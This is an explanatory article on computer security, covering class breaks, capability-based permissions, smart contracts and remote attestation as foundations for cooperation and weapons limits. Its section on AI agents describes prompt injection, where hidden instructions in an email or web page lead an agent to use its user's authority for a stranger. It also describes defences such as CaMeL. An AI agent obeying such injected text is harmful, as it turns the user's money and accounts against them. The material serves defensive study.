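# Computer security as a precondition for cooperation and for limiting automated weapons

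## Two claims about computer security, and the ideas behind them

Computer security is the practice of keeping computers, and the machines they run, under the control of the people entitled to control them. The field has mostly dealt with theft and snooping. Since at least 2017, a small group of writers around the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit that works on nanotechnology, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence, has made two broader claims about its importance. The first is that people and machines can cooperate widely through software only if nobody can turn that software against its users. The second is that automation makes mass killing cheap, and that no limit on automated machines will hold while intruders can take over their software.

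### How computer systems fail

Both arguments depend on a few facts about how computers fail, which a hotel door lock can illustrate. Many hotels have replaced mechanical locks with electronic ones, each containing a small computer that reads a guest's card and controls whether the door unlocks.

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a computer system that lets someone make it do what its owner did not permit. In the hotel, it might be a design mistake that makes the lock accept a card the front desk never issued. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *vulnerability*, also includes weak procedures, so a clerk who hands out replacement cards without checking names would count. An *exploit* is a working method of using a vulnerability, such as a forged card that opens the door. *Malware* is software written to harm or take over the computers it runs on. A malicious program on the front-desk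 computer could make valid cards for an intruder, and every lock in the building would then let the intruder in, even though the locks were working as designed.

A *class break* is one vulnerability that opens every machine of the same type. The security technologist Bruce Schneier explained the idea with hotel locks in *Class Breaks* (2016). Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and someone who picks one may still fail at the next, even if both have the same design. Someone who finds a design flaw in an electronic lock can make a card for any door with that type of lock. If that person publishes the software for making the cards, people with no skill can do the same.

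The example came true just over seven years later, in March 2024, when Ian Carroll, Lennert Wouters and other researchers disclosed flaws in Saflok, a line of locks from the Swiss company Dormakaba. A single pair of forged cards could open every room in a hotel, according to the researchers' statement quoted in Security Management's *Security Vulnerability Allows Attackers Unlock Hotel Rooms*. Saflok systems were installed on 3 million doors in 13,000 properties across 131 countries. Dormakaba had been working with hotels on repairs since early 2023, but only 36 percent of the locks had been updated by the time of the disclosure, according to an account reproduced in Schneier (2024), *Security Vulnerability in Saflok's RFID-Based Keycard Locks*. The locks have no internet connection, so a technician has to visit each door, and some older models need new hardware. Schneier guessed that many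 of the locks would stay vulnerable permanently.

### What an attack costs

Physical defences work largely by making attacks more expensive. No wall is impenetrable, but a thicker one takes a burglar longer to get through, and the burglar has to spend that time again at every house. If finding a flaw and building a working exploit costs F, and each victim adds m, then an attack on n victims costs F + nm, or F/n + m per victim. For a burglar with a crowbar, F is small and m (the travel, the hours, the risk of arrest) is nearly the whole cost. In a software attack, F may be very large while m is close to zero, because copying a program costs nothing and the victims' own machines run it. If an exploit costs $1 million to develop and is used on a million victims, the development cost is $1 per victim.

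Saflok falls between these extremes. The flaws removed the need for a lock-picker's skill, but a thief still had to obtain a card from each hotel and walk up to the door. When devices are connected to a network, an attacker can reach them remotely. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, described how Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new DJI vacuum cleaner with a video game controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the machine communicated with its maker's servers. The credentials for his own vacuum also gave him camera feeds, microphone audio and floor maps from nearly 7,000 others in 24 countries, as Popular Science reported in *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. He had not been looking for a flaw, and gaining access to the other machines took no extra work.

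DJI promised Azdoufal $30,000 and announced that it had already fixed the fault, according to DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes*. The fault was in the company's servers, so DJI could fix it without touching the vacuums. A network connection therefore makes defence easier as well as attack, and much depends on who finds the flaw first.

Exploits also spread from experts to less skilled attackers. In October 2016 an attacker used insecure webcams, video recorders and routers to overwhelm Dyn, a company that many large websites relied on to stay reachable. Twitter, Reddit and Netflix went offline. *Click Here to Kill Everyone* (Schneier, 2017) recounts that the attacker released the code, and that within a week a dozen attack tools were using it. Householders need to worry only about burglars who live near enough to rob them, but anyone who runs a network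 has to withstand the best attacker in the world, because less skilled attackers will get that person's tools.

Class breaks change the pattern of losses as well as their cost. Schneier compares ordinary crime to house fires, which strike a few homes in any year, and class breaks to floods, which strike the whole neighbourhood or nobody. Suppose that each of 1,000 houses has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster every year. If the risks are independent, about one house is lost annually and an insurer can plan for it. If all the houses share one weakness, nothing happens in 999 years out of 1,000, and in the remaining year all of them are lost. The average annual loss is the same, but the variance is 1,000 times larger. The flood comparison understates the danger, because attackers can study the defences and choose when to strike. A long period without a class break is therefore weak evidence that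 a widely used system is safe.

Digital defenders do have one advantage over people who build physical walls, which is that strong digital boundaries take few resources to create. An ordinary processor routinely keeps one program out of another program's memory. Encrypting data takes a fraction of a second, and where the underlying mathematics holds, breaking the encryption takes far longer than any attacker can wait. Extra force also doesn't help against a digital boundary that has no flaws, though enough of it will break any physical door.

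The trouble comes from the openings. Useful programs combine parts that many strangers wrote, and every part needs access to something, but ordinary systems grant far more access than the task requires. A defender who cannot raise m can instead raise F by removing flaws, as the developers of some operating-system kernels have done with machine-checked proofs. The defender can also limit what an attacker gains from a single success, for instance by using object capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both name a resource and give the holder permission to use it.

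### The two arguments, step by step

The Foresight writers make their case in prose and never as a numbered proof. Put in order, the argument about cooperation has three premises.

1. People increasingly cooperate through software that acts for them.
2. Subverted software acts against them.
3. Parties who can neither limit nor detect this avoid deals, or need a central authority.

Therefore wide cooperation needs secure software.

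A traveller who books a room by phone depends on an app, a booking company's servers, a payment system and the lock on the door. The traveller and the hotelier may never meet, and most of their dealings are requests from one program to another. Subverted software works against its user almost by definition. The claim about how people respond is more doubtful, because it includes its own exception. Banks, card companies and booking platforms let strangers deal with each other on insecure machines by absorbing losses and settling disputes, and they charge fees and decide who may take part. Insecurity may therefore only put a middleman at the centre of cooperation, in which case the conclusion holds only if "wide" cooperation means cooperation that doesn't need one.

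The argument about weapons has four premises.

1. Automation removes the need for many willing people in order to kill many.
2. An automated machine obeys whoever controls its software.
3. One attacker can take over many copies at once.
4. Software itself enforces the limits on such machines.

Therefore those limits need secure software.

The claim about many copies applies the idea of a class break to machines that move. The claim about obedience applies to owners as much as to intruders. *Hijacking* is control of a machine by someone its owner did not authorise, and *authorised misuse* is harmful use by the person or body that legitimately controls it. Better protection against hijacking does not stop a government from ordering its own machines to fire on a crowd, and may even make its control firmer. Security helps in that case only if the machine has a limit that even the owner cannot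 remove, such as required approval from a second person. Designing software to enforce a limit against its own owner is harder than designing it to keep strangers out.

The premise about enforcement is also only partly true, because a small battery or a mechanical arming switch restrains a machine whatever its software does. The conclusion states only a necessary condition. Even with secure software, someone would still have to build a limit into the weapon, and armies would still have to accept it.

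### Where the claims come from

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann (2017), in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, connected computer security to two dangers further in the future. These were advanced nanotechnology, or manufacture with atomic precision, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as AI that exceeds human ability at every intellectual task. To guard against nanotechnological weapons, they proposed an automated monitoring network whose parts would watch one another and enforce arms control. To prevent a takeover by one AI, they proposed many AI systems that would serve different owners and hold each other to agreed rules. Both schemes would depend on software, so they called cybersecurity "a prerequisite for the success of our proposed approaches" rather than treating it as one more risk.

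Peterson and colleagues already make most of the later argument. They describe civilisation as a network of people and programs making requests of each other, mostly by mutual consent, which is the starting point of the cooperation argument. They also reason that once AGI systems are at large, only the enforcement mechanisms of other systems will restrain them, and that those mechanisms are no more secure than the platforms they run on. The claim that limits on weapons need secure software applies the same reasoning. They hold that engineers have known most of the techniques needed for secure platforms since the 1960s and 1970s, and that the obstacle is adoption. In an August 2017 interview, which the Foresight Institute summarised in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks: Computer Security and Effective Altruism*, Peterson said that the only effective answer is to change the operating systems everybody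 uses.

That same month the institute held a workshop in San Francisco for 22 participants, including researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Duettmann (2017) reported on it in November in the white paper *Artificial General Intelligence*. The paper describes cybersecurity as a possibly undervalued prerequisite for reliable AGI. It also says that poor cybersecurity could itself cause a catastrophe, with attackers steering cars and drones remotely, and that such attacks could turn ordinary remote-controlled systems into autonomous weapons. This last wording is loose, because a hijacked drone becomes an autonomous weapon only if the intruder's software selects and attacks targets without a further human decision.

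The workshop also produced an objection to strengthening computer security. If states can slow a rival by hacking it, they have less reason to bomb it, so easy cyberattack might save lives. Some participants replied that hacking a rival could itself upset the balance between powers, and the group reached no agreement. The objection holds only if attackers can limit their attacks and keep their tools to themselves. The Dyn attacker's code was in a dozen tools within a week, which suggests that keeping tools private is difficult.

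Cooperation became the central topic in *Gaming the Future* (2022), a book by the same three authors, Duettmann, Miller and Peterson. They ask how civilisation can cooperate better, defend itself better, and do both as AI advances. In the online chapter *Defend Against Physical Threats*, they trace both the hope and the danger to automation, which makes cooperative arrangements easier but also makes violence easier. They add that a human enforcer can refuse an illegitimate order, a check that automated enforcement lacks.

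The revised *Gaming the Future* (Duettmann, 2024), posted on the discussion site LessWrong, claims that computer security is "essential to de-risking cooperation that increasingly takes place virtually" and to "preventing automated weaponizable technologies that make mass-killing trivially easy". The second claim is defensible if it means that secure software can stop an outsider from seizing machines that already exist, and can keep a restriction in force once somebody has installed it. It is too strong if read literally, because no amount of computer security prevents someone from building a killing machine.

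Schneier reached part of the same position by studying consumer devices. In *Click Here to Kill Everyone* he observes that computers used to hold information and now also have sensors and motors, "hands and feet" that let them act on the world. A crash that once would have lost someone a spreadsheet can kill a patient if it happens in a pacemaker. He blames economic incentives for the insecurity. The people who bought the webcams used in the Dyn attack did not know the victims, the manufacturers had moved on to newer models, and neither group had a reason to pay for better software.

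Schneier therefore doesn't expect the market to fix the problem, and calls for a new government agency and legal liability for companies that neglect security. The Foresight authors distrust central solutions and would prefer that secure systems grow within the existing industry until they replace the old ones. Schneier would also leave some machines unconnected if nobody can secure them well enough. This would protect them from network attacks but give up the cooperation that the Foresight authors want secure software to enable.

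## How limited permissions let strangers' software work together

The first premise of the cooperation argument, that software increasingly acts for people, applies at every level of a computer system. A booking site's program calls a payment program to charge a traveller's card, and the payment program calls a smaller program, often written by someone else, to check the card number.

Each of these requests needs an opening in the boundary between two programs, and the danger comes from openings wider than the task requires. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro therefore judge access control (the rules and mechanisms that determine which program or person may use which resource) on two counts. It should provide the rights that cooperation needs, which a system that forbids everything fails to do, and it should limit the spread of rights that would create vulnerabilities.

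The Foresight paper explains the choice with a parcel courier. Someone who wants a present delivered could give the courier a house key and say that the parcel is on the kitchen table, but the courier could then take anything in the house. Handing over the parcel at the door gets the same job done and risks only the parcel.

### Permission by identity and permission by token

On mainstream operating systems, each file has an *access control list*, which names the user accounts that may use it, and a program normally runs under the account of whoever started it. A program that only needs to sort a list of names can therefore delete every file its user owns. Phones are stricter, since an app needs the user's permission before it uses the camera or the contacts, but one approval often covers all the contacts and lasts until the user withdraws it.

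*Object capabilities* are tokens that each give a program access to a specific thing. A sorting program, for example, receives a token for one list and can access nothing else. This follows the principle of *least authority*, which says that a program should get only the permissions its current task needs. Peterson and colleagues trace the approach to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn. Most such systems store tokens separately from ordinary data, so a program cannot forge one by guessing the right digits. The seL4 operating-system kernel and the CHERI processor design both enforce permissions of this kind.

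Textbooks often present lists and tokens as two ways of storing one table, the *access matrix*. Each row is a person or program, each column is a resource, and each cell shows what that person or program may do to that resource. An access control list stores a column, and a program's collection of tokens stores a row. Both methods hold the same information at any one moment, but *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) points out that the table doesn't show how its entries change. Because a list has to name everybody on it, administrators can keep track of user accounts, which change rarely, but not of individual running programs, which start and stop constantly. With tokens, every running program can have its own set of permissions and can give only some of them to a program it starts.

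Lists also separate the name of a resource from the permission to use it. Anyone can type a file's name, and the system then decides whether the program that received the name may open the file.

### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes how this separation caused an accident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run the company's compiler, a program that translates human-readable code into machine instructions. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file there. The directory also held the company's billing records. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one named the billing file. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write to that file, found that it did, and let it overwrite the billing records.

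A deputy, in this sense, is a program that uses permissions from more than one source, here the company and the customer. The customer had no right to access the billing file. The compiler had that right for a different purpose, but it could not indicate whose permission it was using for each file.

The obvious fixes do not work well. If the compiler refused to write to any file in the system directory, it would block people with legitimate access. If it refused to write only to the billing file, other sensitive files would remain exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The engineers eventually added a command that let a program declare whose permission it was using. Some applications then needed more than two sources of permission, and things other than files also needed protection. At one point Hardy counted fourteen "ands" and "ors"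 in the rule for opening a file.

With object capabilities, the engineers would have given the compiler a token for the statistics file alone. A customer who wanted debugging output would have passed the compiler a token for the output file. Since the customer had no token for the billing file, typing its name would have achieved nothing.

Miller and colleagues blame the problem on *ambient authority*, permission that takes effect without the program selecting it. Tokens make the problem avoidable, but a program that tries every token it holds until one works is as easy to confuse as the compiler was. Miller and colleagues also answer an old complaint that nobody can take a token back. Alice can give Bob a token for a small forwarding program that passes his requests to her file. When she switches the forwarder off, Bob's token stops working, and so does every copy he has given away. This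 lets strangers start with a trial and end it if it goes badly.

In a mailing-list reply named after the paper *Capability Myths Demolished*, Gutmann (2015) objected that one can "demolish" any myth with carefully picked examples and solutions that need not work in practice. This criticism is too harsh for the forwarder, which engineers had built into at least one working system. It is fairer for the paper's wider argument, since none of the systems in the paper displaced the mainstream ones.

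### What narrow permissions save

The access matrix also gives a rough measure of how much limiting permissions helps. Suppose a computer runs 10 programs and holds 10 resources worth 100 each. An attacker has a 5 percent chance of subverting any given program, and destroys everything a subverted program can reach. If every program can reach every resource, the expected loss is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 per program, or 500 in total. If each program can reach only two resources, the expected loss is 0.05 × 200 = 10 per program, or 100 in total.

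These sums count some losses twice, because two subverted programs cannot both destroy the same file. If the programs fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40 percent, so the expected loss with full access is about 401. With narrow access, where two programs can reach each resource, it is 97.5. Narrow access therefore cuts the expected loss by a factor of about four, not five. It reduces the chance of losing everything much more, from about 40 percent to less than 1 in 15,000, because the attacker would have to subvert at least five programs.

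The benefit of narrow permissions depends on the programs failing separately. If the ten share one flawed component, a class break subverts all of them or none, and the expected loss is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 with or without narrow permissions. The same is true if the flaw is in the operating system that enforces the permissions.

Engineers can narrow permissions at several scales at once, because functions sit inside modules, modules inside programs, and programs inside machines. Foresight's illustration shows the total exposure as a square divided into nine smaller squares, with the middle one removed. The same step is then repeated within each remaining square. If each level removes one ninth of the remaining exposure, (8/9)<sup>n</sup> is left after n levels, which is about 31 percent after ten and approaches zero as more levels are added.

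The paper calls this picture only illustrative, because nobody knows how to measure the quantities in it. It uses a count of fallible programs and the resources those programs can reach as substitutes for the probability that an attacker can exploit each program and the damage that would follow. The one ninth comes from the geometry of the drawing, not from any real system. The paper names six levels in actual software, from functions up to network services, which would leave 49 percent.

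Old software also stops the process. An engineer can protect everything outside an old program by putting it in a box that has access only to what the program needs. But the program's parts still share all the box's permissions, and nobody can divide those permissions among the parts without rewriting the program. If a fifth of the exposure lies in such boxes, ten levels leave about 45 percent of the original total, and no number of levels can bring it below 20 percent.

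### Six ways to rely on a stranger

Permissions are one way to get good work from somebody else's program. *The Elements of Decision Alignment* (Miller and Tulloh, 2016) treats every request, to a person or a program, as what economists call a principal-agent relationship, in which the principal asks, the agent acts, and each knows things the other does not. The paper lists six techniques for bringing the agent's decisions closer to the principal's wishes. Miller and Tulloh (2017) applied the list to parcel delivery and programming in a lecture with the same title.

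| Technique | Sending a parcel | Using someone else's code |
|---|---|---|
| Select the agent | Choose a courier with a good reputation | Choose a trusted developer |
| Inspect how it works | Seldom possible for a customer | Review the code or prove properties of it |
| Allow certain actions | Hand over the parcel and no keys | Pass in only the permissions the task needs |
| Explain the request | Give an address and instructions | Define a clear interface |
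| Reward cooperation | Pay for delivery | Train a learning system towards a score |
| Monitor the effects | Track the parcel and ask for a receipt | Test the code and report bugs |

Permissions alone do not account for whether a harm benefits the agent. A courier gains nothing by dropping a parcel but may gain by stealing it. No permission can allow delivery while preventing theft, because anyone who can carry a parcel away can also keep it. Payment and reputation manage that risk well enough when the parcel is cheap. They would work badly if the courier also had the keys to a house full of jewellery, a risk the customer can avoid simply by not handing over the keys.

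Miller and Tulloh therefore recommend a "practical" version of least authority, under which an agent can still take some harmful actions but none it would profit from. They think no one can attain the strict version, in which an agent can do exactly what the principal wants and nothing else.

The comparison with couriers is imperfect because cooperation between programs has to rely more on permissions than cooperation between people does. Rewards and reputation influence a program's maker, but an intruder who has taken over the program doesn't care about the maker's reputation. Inspection is also less reliable than it looks. Miller and Tulloh recount a test from Ka-Ping Yee's 2007 dissertation on voting machines, in which reviewers searched about 400 lines of deliberately simple code for three malicious bugs. None of the reviewers, who included Miller, found all three.

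### AI agents that act for their users

An AI agent here is a language model with tools that let it send mail, book travel or spend its user's money. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created for such agents between November 2024 and February 2026. Users often give an agent broad permissions, such as full access to an email account, because they cannot predict what it will need.

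Language models take in instructions and data as one stream of text. In a *prompt injection*, someone places instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Surapani and colleagues classify this as a confused deputy problem, in which the agent uses its user's authority to carry out a stranger's instructions. For example, an agent may have permission to read an inbox that anyone can write to. Agents can mislead each other in the same way. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that developers generally do not train models to question the authority of the sender of an instruction.

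Developers can train a model to resist such instructions, but training only makes attacks less likely to succeed. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead limits what an agent can do after someone has fooled it. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the plumber's latest invoice. One model, the planner, receives only this request and writes a short program that finds the newest email from the plumber, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the email and returns those two values. Hidden text in the email cannot add a step to the program, because the planner never reads the email.

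The text could still supply a false account number. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its origin and who may access it, and ordinary code checks the labels against a policy before every action. A policy might block payment to an account whose number came from an email until the user confirms it.

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security tests in areas such as email, banking and travel booking (*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, 2026). CaMeL completed 67 percent of the tasks, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025). Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company and were proposing their own additions to CaMeL, attribute many of the failures to a default policy that treats all outside data as equally risky. CaMeL also roughly doubles the number of calls to a model, and someone has to write and maintain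 a policy for every tool.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) extended the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Such an agent normally decides each click after seeing the result of the last one, but a protected planner must not see the screen. The planner therefore writes a plan in advance with branches for what might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice, and the second model identifies which one appears. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with fewer than 4 for AgentDojo tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the protected agents kept at most 57 percent of the performance of frontier models. Some smaller models improved by up to 19 percent because they worked better from a complete plan.

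In exchange for that loss, the user gets a guarantee that outside text cannot add an action to the plan. False information can still lead the agent to take a harmful branch that the planner wrote for another purpose, for instance when a web page disguises an advertisement as a routine button. Policies help less with clicks than with payments, because a payment has a clear meaning that code can check, while a click at a given point on the screen might log in, delete a file or open a malicious site. Foerster and colleagues tested other checks, such as using a second model, but these only make deception less likely.

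Other designs from 2026 make permissions more precise. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that each permission specify a resource, an operation, a limit on value, an expiry date and any approval the action needs. An agent might then be allowed to spend up to 400 euros with one airline before Friday. If it passes part of the job to a second agent, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) would limit the second agent to permissions that everyone in the chain holds. *PACE* (2026) places the permission check at the last point before an action has an outside effect. Surapani and colleagues still see a major gap in limiting the combined effect of actions that are each permissible alone. For example, an agent that may spend 50 euros per purchase can empty an account if nobody limits the number of purchases.

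### Objections

Least authority creates work, because somebody has to decide what each program needs. If the system asks the user every time, the user soon approves requests without reading them. Designers can sometimes build the decision into something the user already does. For example, picking a document in a file-selection window can also give the program permission to use that document and no other. This is harder with an AI agent, because its purpose is to spare the user such choices. Tallam and Miller would let agents read harmless material freely and ask for a quick confirmation before risky changes to the user's own files. They would keep the strictest checks for actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders, such as transferring money.

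Users can also give permissions to the wrong party. A fraudster can trick someone into handing over a token, just as with a password. The damage is usually smaller because a token covers one resource rather than the whole account, but it can still be serious if that resource is the user's savings.

Another objection to tokens is that they make it harder to assign blame. An access control list ties each action to an account, so an administrator can see which account misbehaved and suspend it. But a token works for whoever holds it, and the administrator may learn from the record only that some holder used it. Miller, Donnelley and Karp, in *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems*, accept that lists are better for dealing with abuse afterwards, while tokens are better for preventing it. They argue that a good system needs both. Their example is a wiki, which can let strangers edit its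 pages because they can't alter the page history, so an editor can undo any vandalism and then block the vandal.

A protocol called Horton adds identities to a token system. If Alice wants to share Carol's service with Bob, Carol creates a separate entry point for him and labels it with his identity. If Bob abuses the service, Carol can close his entry point and leave Alice's open. This works only if Carol has reason to believe that Bob is not Alice under another name, and a protocol cannot establish that by itself.

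Permissions for AI agents are moving towards the same combination. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), each permission records who holds it, for what purpose, and how many times it may be passed on, so that an agent cannot keep using it after someone revokes it. Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. Their review of 89 sources found few documented deployments that reliably achieve all three.

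## Agreements that computers carry out or prove

Narrow permissions limit the harm a stranger's program can do, but they can't make the stranger keep a promise. A hotelier who has taken a deposit can still refuse to provide the room. People usually rely on a court for this, or on a company that both sides trust. A small trader dealing with someone on another continent may have no practical access to either, and rival governments have no court that can compel them. Such parties can instead let a program that neither controls carry out the agreement, or use machines that prove to each side what software the other is running.

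### Smart contracts

A *smart contract* is a program that holds digital money or other assets and transfers them according to rules in its code. It runs on a *blockchain*, a shared record of transactions that many independently owned computers store and update by an agreed procedure. Ethereum, launched in 2015, is the best-known blockchain for such programs.

Suppose a traveller and a hotelier publish a contract for a $300 deposit as code on a network of computers. The code will pay the hotelier when the traveller confirms arrival, and will refund the traveller if the hotelier cancels. To pay the deposit, the traveller's phone creates a transaction and signs it with a secret key. One computer on the network puts the transaction into a block and sends the block to the rest. Each of them runs the contract's code on the same inputs and rejects the block if its result differs. Once the network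 accepts the block, the contract holds the $300. When the traveller signs a confirmation of arrival, the same procedure pays the hotelier. An attacker would have to control a large share of the network to force a different outcome, whereas a cheat at an ordinary booking company needs to control only one server.

The contract cannot observe the hotel, though. If the traveller arrives and refuses to confirm, someone outside the software has to settle the dispute. Smart contracts work best when both sides of the bargain are digital, as when two people swap one digital currency for another.

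The computers on a blockchain run a contract's code as written, whereas a judge can ask what the parties to a badly worded contract meant. Usually nobody can change the code after publication unless its developers provided a way. Someone who finds a vulnerability can therefore take money in a way that the code allows but the parties never intended.

### The DAO and Bybit

The DAO (short for "decentralised autonomous organisation") was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. In spring 2016 investors put about $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency, into it. They were supposed to vote on which projects it would fund. Under its published terms, the code took priority over any description in ordinary language.

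When investors withdrew their share, the code sent them the ether before reducing their recorded balance. On 17 June 2016 an attacker exploited this with a program that responded to each payment by requesting the same withdrawal again, before the balance had changed. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million to $60 million. Updating the balance before sending the payment would have prevented the theft.

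The DAO's own code failed, while Ethereum, the network it ran on, worked as designed. Ethereum's users still fixed the problem by changing Ethereum itself. The fund's rules kept the attacker from spending the stolen ether for several weeks, and in July most of the people who ran the network settled the dispute by adopting a software change that moved the ether to a new contract, from which investors could reclaim their money. A minority refused because they thought rewriting the record defeated the purpose of having one, and they continued the old version as Ethereum Classic.

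On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about 400,000 ether, worth around $1.5 billion, from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft known at the time. Bybit kept the ether in a wallet run by a smart contract, which released funds only if several employees signed. The thieves had compromised the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied the wallet software, and used it to alter the web page where Bybit's staff reviewed transactions. The page showed a routine transfer, but the staff signed an instruction that gave the thieves control of the wallet. Because the signatures were genuine, the contract carried out the instruction. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

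The failure was in the layer between the contract and the people who used it, not in the contract's code. A separate device that displayed the real instruction would have given the signers a chance to stop.

### Blockchains as a security test

The Foresight text describes blockchains as a hopeful exception to the general insecurity of software. Anyone who finds a flaw can collect the reward immediately, and the victims usually have nobody to compensate them. Insecure systems are therefore likely to fail early and in public, leaving only extremely secure ones. These could become the basis of software that withstands attacks large enough to destroy conventional systems.

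Attacks weed out flawed contracts. Suppose half of all new contracts have a serious flaw, and that each year thieves find and empty 30 percent of the remaining flawed ones. Among contracts created at the same time, about 17 percent (0.7<sup>5</sup>) of the flawed ones remain after five years, and the flawed share of the survivors has fallen from 50 percent to 14 percent. But new contracts keep arriving, so contracts as a whole never become as safe as the oldest ones.

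The Bybit theft shows a more serious problem with the argument. A system's record is evidence only about attacks that people have already tried on parts that stay the same. Safe's contracts had held large sums for years, but the attackers instead targeted a developer's computer and a web page, which change all the time. The theft also did not put Bybit out of business, because it borrowed enough ether to keep paying its customers.

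Some failures also cause no visible loss. Secret, a smart-contract network with a market value of $57 million, is meant to keep its users' transactions confidential. It relies on a single master key, which every participating server stores in a protected part of its processor. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) obtained that key with equipment that cost less than $1,000. A spy who had done the same would have had good reason to keep quiet, and the network would still have appeared secure.

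The Foresight claim is believable for short, public, unchanging code that holds money anyone could steal. It doesn't extend to the websites, suppliers and hardware that people need to use that code.

### Programs that read each other

Parties can also keep their own programs and let each other read them. Game theorists study this possibility with the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each. In the one-shot version, the players never meet again, so neither can punish the other later.

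In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has players submit programs instead of choosing actions directly. Each program can read the text of both programs before it picks an action. In the paper's example, two programmers each decide whether to open their disk space to public use. If both submit the program "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect," the texts match, so both cooperate and get a payoff of 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching alone, so Tennenholtz calls this pair of programs a *program equilibrium*.

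Tennenholtz proved that the method works for any game with finitely many players and strategies. Each player has a *threat point*, the lowest payoff that the other players can force on them by acting together. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1. Programs that read each other can sustain any combination of strategies that gives every player at least their threat point, because the programs can all be written to punish a player who submits a different program.

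Agreements between programs that read each other's code can be unfair. If one program always cooperates and the other cooperates only half the time, the first player averages 1.5 and the second averages 4. Neither has a reason to back out, because both do better than the 1 they would get if both defected. Reading each other's code doesn't help them settle on a fairer split.

Requiring an exact copy is also fragile, since one extra space in the text would turn cooperation into mutual defection. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents programs that cooperate without having identical code. A simple version searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Two such programs cooperate with each other. If a proof existed that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, and by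 a result in logic called Löb's theorem, this implies that such a proof exists. These programs never cooperate with an opponent that defects. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) presents a program that doesn't need proofs. It usually simulates its opponent's response to it and does the same, but it cooperates outright with a small probability, so that two copies don't simulate each other endlessly.

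### How much doubt an agreement can bear

All these results assume that the code a player reads is the code that runs. Let p be the chance that it isn't, and suppose that the hidden code defects. A player who cooperates on seeing a matching program gets 3 with probability 1 − p and 0 with probability p, or 3(1 − p) on average. A player who always defects gets 1. Conditional cooperation is at least as good when 3(1 − p) ≥ 1, so p can be as high as 2/3. People can therefore cooperate through very unreliable machines when a betrayed player loses only what defecting would have earned.

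If the betrayed player loses 10, the condition becomes 3(1 − p) − 10p ≥ 1, so p can be no higher than 2/13, or about 15 percent. For a loss of L, the limit is 2/(3 + L), which is about 2 percent if L is 100 and 0.2 percent if L is 1,000.

Higher stakes therefore lower the limit on tolerable insecurity only if they increase the loss from betrayal relative to the gain from cooperation. Multiplying every payoff by 1,000 leaves the limit unchanged. The limit is lower for a country that might save some money by disarming but might be conquered if its rival cheats. A court or an insurer that covers part of the loss raises the limit without making any computer safer.

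The value of p also depends on the stakes. A player gets 5 for betraying a cooperator and 3 for cooperating, so any self-interested player who can show false code will do it, and a larger gain justifies spending more on the forgery. The parties need a way to prove what code is running, and it must stay reliable when the stakes are high.

### Remote attestation

*Remote attestation* is a signed statement from hardware that proves to a distant party which software is running. It usually comes from a *trusted execution environment*, a processor feature that keeps one computation separate from everything else on the machine. Even someone with full control of the operating system should be unable to read or alter what happens inside. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how attestation works in SEV-SNP, the version that the chip maker AMD builds into its server processors.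 In outline:

1. AMD gives each processor its own secret during manufacture, and issues certificates for the signing keys that come from it.
2. When a protected system starts, a small security processor inside the chip computes a *hash* of its initial memory. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data changes.
3. The protected system requests a report. The request normally includes a fresh random number from the distant party, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
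4. The security processor signs a report containing the hash, the system's configuration and the version of the chip's *firmware*, its built-in software.
5. The distant party checks the signature against a chain of certificates that ends with AMD's root key.
6. The distant party compares the hash with that of the software it expected, and sends its data only if they match.

Two companies could each read the other's program, compute its hash, and have their own program cooperate only after receiving a valid report with that hash. This is the practical counterpart of Tennenholtz's comparison of texts.

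According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the system, users must still trust AMD to have built no back door into the chip, to have shipped firmware without exploitable flaws, and to protect its root keys. They must also trust whoever houses the machine not to tamper with it physically. Attestation proves which code the machine loaded, but that code may be faulty. Even a perfect attestation of The DAO's contract would only have confirmed that the code with the withdrawal flaw was running.
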